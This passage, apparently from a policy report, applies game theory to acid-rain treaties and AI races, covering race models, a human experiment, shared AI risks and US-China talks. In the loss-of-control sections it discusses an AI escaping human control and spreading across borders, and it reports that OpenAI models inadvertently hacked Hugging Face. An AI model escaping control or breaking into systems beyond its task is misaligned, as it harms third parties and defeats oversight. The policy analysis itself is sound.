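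These cases help explain why Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's 1994 typology predicted countries' positions well for ozone but, for acid rain, worked only for vulnerable countries with low costs. Part of the reason may be that a single score for vulnerability doesn't reflect the different paths of the two pollutants. A country vulnerable to ozone loss benefits from everyone's cuts, including its own, but a country vulnerable to acid rain may gain almost nothing from its own cuts, as Norway did, or almost nothing from other countries' cuts, as Britain did.

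The scores are also crude. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta divided countries into high and low using thresholds or averages, and they acknowledge that this is less reliable when countries differ little. They stress that governments act on the risk they perceive. A country can therefore move from one group to another without any change in its environment, as West Germany did when scientists reported on its forests.

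Later negotiations used much more detailed evidence about who was harmed. In 1988 the parties to the convention decided to base new limits on critical loads, meaning the most pollution an ecosystem can take without significant harm. Each country was to map its own. A computer model then calculated the cheapest way to reduce the damage, and in 1994 governments agreed on a second sulphur protocol, which set a separate ceiling for each country instead of the flat 30 percent cut. Members of an agreement in Na and Shin's model have no such flexibility, because countries with equal costs must all make the same cut.

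The 1994 protocol was more ambitious than the one before it, even though states by then largely knew who was harmed. Britain signed it, but its power stations were already switching from coal to gas, which made cuts cheaper.

### When evidence recruits a state and when it loses one

A state that had expected to suffer little will join the others in making cuts once it learns that it is as exposed as they are, but one that had expected an average share of the harm will leave if it learns that the cuts would mainly benefit someone else. Another calculation with the three-country model shows that a state may leave even if the evidence contains no information about its own harm.

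Suppose the countries know that their harm values are 1, 2 and 3, and scientists then discover further damage that raises the total from 6 to 9. If the new damage falls on the two less-harmed countries, all three may end up with a value of 3, which makes an agreement among all three stable. But if it all falls on the worst-hit country, the values become 1, 2 and 6. The middle country's own harm is unchanged, but its payoff would now be 13.5 inside an agreement of all three and 30 outside. Because members cut for the benefit of the whole group, staying in would require it to make much larger cuts that mostly help the worst-hit country.

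Total harm rises by the same amount in both cases, which is good evidence within the model that the distribution of harm can decide the outcome when its size does not. West Germany's discovery resembled the case in which the less harmed countries catch up. The reports from its forests described additional damage, which gave West Germany a reason to act without suggesting that Sweden or Norway would be harmed any less.

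If new evidence shows greater harm only to the country that was already worst hit, that country has to pay the others to cooperate, and it can afford to pay more. With values of 1, 2 and 6, it could pay the other two the 46.5 they would need to stay and still be 21 better off than if it left. Finland has done something similar on a small scale. According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, it has been willing to pay to reduce pollution in the Russian regions across its border because that pollution harms Finland.

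## How a shared catastrophe changes the game in models of an AI race

Finland can pay to reduce pollution in Russia without worrying that Russia will gain power over it. Holding back in a race to build the most advanced AI is riskier, because a state that stops while its rival continues may end up at the rival's mercy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that such a race can have at most one winner. But they warn that people could lose control of the winning system, which would endanger everyone, including the state that built it.

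The goal of the race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly every intellectual task, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. As with nuclear winter, a state's own action could harm it even if no enemy responded. A state can avoid the smoke from its own nuclear attack by not attacking, but holding back in an AI race still leaves it exposed to whatever its rival builds.

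### How much harm it takes to change the game

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains 4, its rival loses 3, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.3. If both race, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.4. Let *h* be the harm a state itself suffers if the catastrophe happens. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 4 − 0.3*h*, and its rival has −3 − 0.3*h*. If both race, each has an expected payoff of −0.4*h*.

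| Own harm, *h* | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −6 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 0 | −2 | −9 | −8 | Assurance game |
| 40 | 0 | −8 | −15 | −16 | Holding back is dominant |

If *h* is 10, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. If *h* is 20, a state will hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but will race if it expects its rival to race. If *h* is 40, a state does better by holding back even if its rival races.

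The game changes at two values of *h*. Racing against a state that holds back wins a prize of 4 but brings an expected loss of 0.3*h*, so it stops being worthwhile when *h* passes 13.3. Racing against a state that is also racing avoids a loss of 3 and adds only 0.1 to the chance of catastrophe, so it remains worthwhile until *h* reaches 30.

In the simple pollution example, a large enough rise in *L* moved a state straight from never cutting to always cutting. Here, intermediate values of *L* produce an assurance game, because the first state to race creates most of the danger. A state that holds back lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 if its rival also holds back, but by only 0.1 if its rival races. DeCanio and Fremstad used a similar premise, that one large polluter could cause a catastrophe alone, when they argued that severe danger can turn the climate problem into an assurance game.

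A state's beliefs about its own harm matter as much as the truth. Suppose *h* is really 40 for a state, but its leaders expect only a quarter of that harm, perhaps because they think most of the damage would stay in the rival's country. They will act as if *h* were 10, and race. Evidence that the catastrophe would reach them too could change their minds without making the other state feel safer. In the models of climate agreements, a larger share of the harm for one country meant a smaller share for another. By contrast, learning that a loss of control of AI would ruin China as well as the United States raises the total expected harm without reducing the expected American loss.

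### Arguments that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use assumptions that supporters of an AI race already make to argue against racing. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had called for a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that states understand this and put their own survival first.

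Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. First, a rival that saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Second, a system able to defeat a superpower would threaten its owner if it escaped control, and control would be hardest to keep during the very rapid progress that a decisive advantage requires. Third, whoever controlled the system would have so much power at home that democracy might not survive. They conclude that the race is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

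The argument is less convincing to anyone who rejects its assumptions. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, being first may bring no decisive advantage, and states have less reason to race or to fear the race. The assumption that states are well informed also matters a great deal, because governments may not understand the danger until they see evidence of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and a state that thinks it would be catastrophic but extremely unlikely may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

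*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) revises the assumptions behind racing one at a time and shows how the game changes. The table gives one side's payoffs at each step. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Assumption | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
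| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and only the last is an assurance game. In these tables, greater danger alone does not change the ranking of outcomes, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the danger only when both sides race. A lone racer could also lose control of its system. If that risk brought its payoff below 3, the second step would be enough to produce an assurance game.

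They give several reasons why winning may be worth less than it seems. Dominance might require a long lead, which rivals could shorten by stealing the model, training their own systems on its answers or sabotaging the project. If the winner lost control of its AI, no state would be dominant. Their case for greater danger also rests on preventive war, misuse of AI by whoever controls it and a gradual transfer of power to machines.

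### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to prefer pausing to racing. In the paper's model, pausing means developing AI slowly and safely. A pausing state can still finish first, but racing improves its chances. If a racer wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose *C*. The paper measures *C* against the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

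The table shows what their formulas imply for two equally capable states. Above the first threshold, each state pauses if the other does, and above the second, it pauses regardless.

| Assumptions | First threshold for *C* | Second threshold for *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
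| Each state believes the risk is 5% | 6.8 | 32 |

The last row goes slightly beyond the published model, in which a safer race is also slower. A government that merely underestimates the risk still gets the full advantage of speed, so the catastrophe has to be about four times as harmful before that government prefers to pause.

Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Below the first, they race even if both know the race could end in disaster. Unequal states can behave differently. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning when both race or both pause will pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1. The weaker state keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.7, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

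An influential 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman capped the harm from a catastrophe at the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues find assurance games because they remove that cap. Their conclusion that a pause can serve a state's own interest therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe would be as well as on who would suffer. They assume that a catastrophe would harm both states equally.

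The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Their typical forecast for human extinction is around 5 percent, but many put the chance of some very bad outcome higher. Dung also co-wrote this paper, and two other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Anyone can check the formulas, but the choice of 15 percent deserves the same scrutiny as the weapons laboratories' assumptions about soot.

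### A race that continues over time

Real competitors can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

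The result depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single constant rate that summarizes the risk of disaster over an endless race. They compare two strategies, racing at top speed and "pacing", in which companies that are level with safety move ahead only as fast as safety does.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are stable.
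- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The term 1 − *g* is the extra speed a company gets by racing instead of pacing. If both companies race, each one's profit growth rises by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a company speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same, its profit growth rises by (1 − *g*)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so it could lead to either a permanent race or permanent restraint, depending on what each company expects of the other.

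When both outcomes are stable, each company can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. This threat is more credible than the severe penalties for free-riding that Barrett doubted, because racing is a company's best response to a rival that always races. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the gain from racing ahead.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten that delay.

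They wrote the model after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier in September 2026. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A state could lose far more than future profits, which would make restraint easier. But in the model, safety improves at the same rate however fast the companies go, which leaves out the possibility that a race would take time and people away from safety research.

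### What people do when the winner bears the risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

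Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
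|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. They later added a 10 percent version, in which players made unsafe choices more often, and this difference was statistically significant. The players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

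The prize helps explain why such a high maximum risk had so little effect. Suppose an opponent always plays safe and the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length. A player who also always plays safe will tie and earn 59 units. One unsafe choice is enough to win outright, and even with the 90 percent maximum it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so it would earn the player about 99 units on average.

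The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's behaviour, with the odds more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen unsafely in the previous round. The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. Both findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance.

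The experiment resembles an AI race because only one side wins the prize, but it does not test a shared catastrophe. A loser kept its earnings however recklessly either player had behaved, so safe players had nothing to fear from an opponent's recklessness. If a setback had ruined both players, holding back would have protected each player less, but both would have shared an interest in avoiding the setback. The experiment cannot show which effect would matter more.

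In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. The models' strategies differed widely, and some choices changed when the researchers presented the same rules differently. Simulated players are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about people, let alone governments.

### Does the exclusive prize still favour racing?

Critics of a pause argue that states still have a reason to race even when they share the risk. If a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, most of the danger will exist whatever a state does. Racing adds a little to that danger but reduces the chance that the rival will dominate. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that soon after the 2025 call for a ban, the head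 of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

The numerical example supports the critics on this point. If its rival is racing, a state's decision depends on how much its own racing would add to the chance of catastrophe, not on how high that chance already is. If a second racer raised the chance only from 0.30 to 0.31, a state would keep racing unless its own harm from a catastrophe exceeded 300. A state that considers itself more careful than its rival may even believe that joining the race would lower the chance, say from 0.30 to 0.25. For that state, evidence of greater shared harm would strengthen the case for racing.

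Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race by convincing the rival that it has no safer choice. A state can also use diplomacy or deterrence to influence its rival. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival would race no matter what, so they only partly answer the objection.

They also dispute that a second racer adds little danger. If competition doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next. Tests that reveal a dangerous system would be of little use if competition kept everyone from stopping. In the example, if a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.6, a state would hold back even if the other state raced once its own harm from a catastrophe passed 10, instead of 30.

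In an assurance game, the answer to the objection depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If a state's own harm is 20, it should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If its own harm is 14, it needs to be almost 90 percent sure that its rival will. As with the island's sea wall, the greater the harm, the less a state needs to trust its rival in order to cooperate.

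Inspections could provide some of that trust. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on AI chips, propose fitting chips with tamper-resistant processors that can prove how the chips have been used. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if its two processors disagreed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that more efficient methods may eventually allow developers to build advanced AI without huge, visible data centres.

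### When the two sides disagree about the probability

Inspections can show that a rival has stopped, but not how dangerous it would have been to continue. In the example, the probability of catastrophe and the harm to a state affect its choice only through their product, so halving either has the same effect. A state that put the probabilities at a hundredth of the values above would race even if its harm from a catastrophe were 1,000.

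Disagreement about the danger is likely. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale, and the rest put it lower. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Governments may therefore also disagree about the size of the prize.

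Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same known cost, and leave differing beliefs to later work. The next table uses the numerical example to show the possible effects of such differences. A worried state accepts the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, while a sceptical state thinks they are lower. Each state knows what the other believes.

| Own harm of each state | Sceptic's estimate of the probabilities | Worried state | Sceptical state |
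|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half | Races | Races |
| 40 | Half | Holds back | Holds back |
| 40 | A quarter | Holds back | Races |

In the first row, the sceptic races whatever the other state does. The worried state would hold back if the other state were worried too, but it races because it knows the sceptic will, so one state's doubt is enough to make both race.

The same degree of doubt does not start a race in the second row. The worried state now holds back whatever the sceptic does, and the sceptic considers the danger too great to race alone. In the third row, greater doubt leads the sceptic to race alone. The sceptic expects to gain 1, while the worried state expects to lose 15. This resembles Gertler's warning about nuclear winter, that self-deterrence is safe only if both sides believe the evidence.

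A sceptical state can join an agreement without accepting the worried state's estimate of the danger. In the first row, it would still prefer that both held back, since it expects to lose 4 in a race. But it expects to do better by 1 if it races alone than if both hold back. A penalty for racing of more than 1 would remove that temptation and make holding back the worried state's best choice whatever the sceptic did. Both would then hold back, even though they still disagreed about the danger.

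## Which AI risks would reach every state, and which governments treat as shared

Models of an AI race assume that a catastrophe would ruin both rivals, but many of the dangers people associate with AI would not. A government that fears unemployment or an enemy's drones may see little reason to cooperate with the country that builds the technology. As President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan worked to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Yet in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) lists several dangers that he thinks threaten both countries. Terrorists could use AI to make new bioweapons or paralyse critical infrastructure, military systems could start a war by accident, automated trading could crash the markets, and a powerful AI system could pursue aims its makers never intended.

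A danger fits the claim best if it would harm the state that built the AI, if no state could protect itself alone, and if no state would gain from another's loss. The table compares five risks on these points:

| Risk | Would it harm the state that built the AI? | Could a state protect itself alone? | Would one state's loss be another's gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, probably first | Not if the system can spread | Only if the harm stays local |
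| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | Partly, with vaccines and border controls | Hardly ever |
| Attacks on shared software and cryptography | Yes, if it uses the same systems | Largely, by replacing them in time | Often, through spying and sabotage |
| Military advantage | Not unless it leads to war | Partly, by building up its own forces | Yes |
| Job loss and concentrated wealth | Some of its workers, though the country may gain overall | Largely, if it can tax the gains | Partly |

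These answers are judgements, and several could change as AI and the defences against it develop.

### Loss of control

An AI system that escaped human control would probably do its first damage in the country that built it, because it would be running there. If the damage stayed there, that state would have a strong reason to be careful even without an agreement, but its rivals would have little reason to help and might welcome the accident. Whether the damage would spread therefore mainly affects how states treat each other's projects.

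Suppose an American company has a safety method that would cut the chance of a disaster at a Chinese project from 10 percent to 5 percent. The disaster would do 100 units of harm to the United States if it spread there. Sharing the method would also make China more competitive, which would do 2 units of harm to the United States. Sharing would prevent 5 units of expected harm to the United States if the disaster were certain to spread, and none if it were certain to stay in China. American officials should share the method if they think the chance of spreading is above 40 percent.

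One reason to expect the harm to spread is that much of the world uses the same software, so a system that could break into American computers could probably break into many others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. The attack harmed a company other than the developer, but both companies are American, and one break-in is far from a worldwide disaster.

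The harm might stay local, because the most capable systems need large numbers of specialized chips. An escaped copy might have few places to run, and people could switch off the data centres that hosted it. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes cheaper to run. A system might also do damage abroad from its own data centre, for example by attacking foreign networks.

Other people doubt that anyone will lose control of AI in the near future. Sullivan notes that some see AI as a "normal" technology whose full adoption will take decades, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. A government that takes the first view could accept that a loss of control would harm every state and still refuse to do much to prevent it. Evidence about who would suffer would not change its mind, because it thinks the harm is unlikely.

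### Pandemics and vaccines kept at home

AI could help people with little training to make a dangerous virus, for example by correcting their mistakes in the laboratory. The virus would spread beyond the country whose AI had helped to make it. Few governments could gain from releasing one, because they could not infect an enemy's population without also infecting their own. A state that vaccinated its people first might be an exception, but it would struggle to keep the programme secret.

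But states can keep vaccines for their own people, and rich countries bought most of the early doses against Covid-19. Suppose that a country would lose 40 in a pandemic before a vaccine was ready and another 60 afterwards. If it had its own vaccine programme, at a cost of 5, its total loss would fall from 100 to 45, and it would still gain by paying 20 to prevent the outbreak. If it could make vaccines quickly enough to lose only 10 in the first wave, its total loss would be 15, and prevention would no longer be worth 20 to it, although countries without vaccines would still lose 100.

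Better national defences therefore make this danger less universal, and AI may well improve those defences. But Sullivan worries about bioweapons that evade detection or treatment, which would remove much of that protection.

Prevention also depends on the least careful country. If one country's companies release AI that can help people make viruses, restrictions elsewhere achieve little. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that criticizes American policy towards China, acknowledges that Chinese companies had released some advanced models without the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that companies such as Anthropic consider important. It adds that Anthropic had apparently tested two models from China's DeepSeek and decided they were not dangerous. A more capable model released without such safeguards could endanger every country, including China.

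### Cryptography: the same weakness but unequal warning

Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages by scrambling them with mathematics that is very hard to reverse without a key. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models, according to *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries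 break them or only make them less secure than experts had believed.

The weakness exposes everyone who uses the affected algorithms, including the United States, because the mathematics is the same in every country. China has its own encryption standards, so outsiders cannot tell how exposed Chinese systems are until someone names those algorithms.

But governments did not all learn of the weakness at the same time. The companies promptly told the US government about it and consulted officials there on what to disclose and when, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie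 Whitehouse, did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery. He said the threat would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests he was thinking of other states.

A state with early warning can replace its own systems while others still depend on the old ones. Suppose two states have the same weakness in their systems and both know how to exploit it. For each year that a state keeps its old systems, it loses 10 units from stolen secrets and the other state gains 6. One state takes a year to switch and the other takes four. The faster state loses 10 and gains 24, a net gain of 14, so its share of the harm is negative. The slower state loses 40 and gains 6.

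There is no public evidence that the United States has used the discovery to spy, and it had a good reason to keep the details secret, because publishing them would have helped attackers before most organizations could switch. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum algorithms, but using it would require a quantum computer that nobody has yet built.

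The American government also gave other countries a useful warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, publicly urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Other countries can use the same standards. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of Britain's internet traffic, and that automatic updates would bring it to ordinary users. Countries with older computers and fewer specialists will probably take longer to switch. The NSA says America's adversaries are copying encrypted messages now to read them later, and no country can protect messages that an enemy has already copied.

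The discovery may also have led the US government to restrain its own companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been in private talks with the government since the summer. They told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

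VandeHei does not name his sources. If he is right, a government that opposed slowing AI in general sought restraint in one area, without any treaty, because it expected harm to American systems. That fits the condition for acting alone, *λL* > *c*. The expected harm did not lead the government to cooperate with China, because the same evidence gave officials more reason to keep the research secret. Anthropic and OpenAI argued against restricting American research because "American labs are not the only research labs".

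Governments face a similar choice over ordinary software. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and called for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water plants and other services, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). When a company publishes a repair for a flaw, it also protects customers in rival countries. But a government that finds a flaw and keeps it secret may be able to use it as a weapon, so governments help decide whether this kind of harm will be shared.

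### Military power and lost income

A military advantage is valuable only because the other side lacks it, so evidence that AI will transform warfare gives each state a reason to develop military AI faster. Accidents, however, could harm both sides. Sullivan warns that as American and Chinese forces use AI to make decisions more quickly, an automated system could start a war that neither government wanted. But a state that slows its weapons down to avoid accidents may lose some of the advantage it wanted.

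Job losses from AI can also benefit one country at another's expense. Suppose AI replaces call-centre work worth 10 billion dollars a year in a country with no AI companies of its own. The foreign customers now pay an American company 3 billion for the same service and save 7 billion. American workers may lose their jobs too, but the United States can tax the company and use the money to help them. The other country could ask the United States for some of the gains, but it would not be offering protection from a common danger in return.

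### What governments say

The most specific US and Chinese commitments on AI concern accidents with weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for people to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan admits that this may sound like "low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person would disagree. The agreement still took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language and talks with the United States would separate China from Russia. Agreement can be slow even when both sides would plainly suffer from an accident and the promise requires little of them.

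Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The presidents met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

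*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

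These commitments fit the claim because they concern losses from which neither side would gain, but they are weak evidence for it because both sides give up so little by making them. An alert channel, for example, does not slow anybody's research. Former American officials also told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which it would want even if it saw China purely as a rival.

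Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the Chinese government on AI, has said that if one country is unsafe, all countries are unsafe. That would be true of a virus or an AI system that could spread across borders, but not of a military advantage, because one country's weakness may make its rival feel safer.

Trump usually describes AI as a contest. In July 2026 he told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which published it. In September he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China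 Safety Coordination* (2026). A government can believe, without contradiction, that AI threatens everyone and that the winner will gain an enormous advantage. Whether it chooses to cooperate or race then depends on whether it considers the threat or the advantage larger.

France launched a Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. The text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes the opportunities and risks of advanced AI as "inherently global". It adds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Its reasoning is that AI models cross borders in their development, use and effects. This reasoning explains why many countries have an interest in the same models, but not which countries would be harmed if something went wrong, or how badly.

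*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the call. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States and China, the states whose restraint would matter most. The nuclear-armed states likewise did not join the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

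Countries that describe a risk as global can still disagree about how to respond. In September, leaders from more than 20 countries appealed for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

Most developing countries have no advanced AI projects to restrain, so they resemble the countries outside a nuclear war. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria joined the United States and China in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". But developing countries worry about missing AI's benefits. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them build their own AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A government that wants faster access to AI may be reluctant to support limits on AI development,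 even if it expects that an accident would harm its country.

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier.

Expert surveys do not settle whether AI risks would be shared. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Extinction would by definition reach every state, so the answers show how likely the researchers think a universal catastrophe is, but not whether they expect smaller accidents to spread across borders. Officials have more influence on what states do, and they may see the danger differently.

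### What governments do

American controls on chip exports are in tension with the talk of common threats. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept these controls out of its September proposal. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened them again by adding restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organizations can rent computing power.

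Afterwards Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. China has used similar pressure. In autumn 2025 it imposed what Sullivan calls "extreme" export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for microchips and other parts of AI systems.

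A government could fear a worldwide catastrophe but want to slow only China, because it trusts its own companies more than China's. The chip controls therefore do not prove that American officials see the danger only as a contest. But if a government also feared that its own companies might lose control of their AI, it would have a reason to slow them too. Trump has resisted calls to slow American companies, arguing that it would help China catch up.

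The US government may be more cautious in private than in public. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Whatever its reasons, the administration was willing to give up some speed. But secret restraint does little to reassure China, which cannot respond to what it does not know about.

The Cairo Review essay argues that the chip controls prevent progress on safety, because international safeguards cannot work without China. It also warns that China might act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Controls intended to protect the United States from Chinese AI could then contribute to a war that harmed both countries.

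The 2026 talks count against the strongest version of this argument, because the two governments kept talking while the United States tightened the controls. But they made more progress on alerts and human control than on anything that would slow the race. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that agricultural trade was easier to agree on than AI or chip controls, and he thought easy agreements could help build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

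### Where rivals could work together

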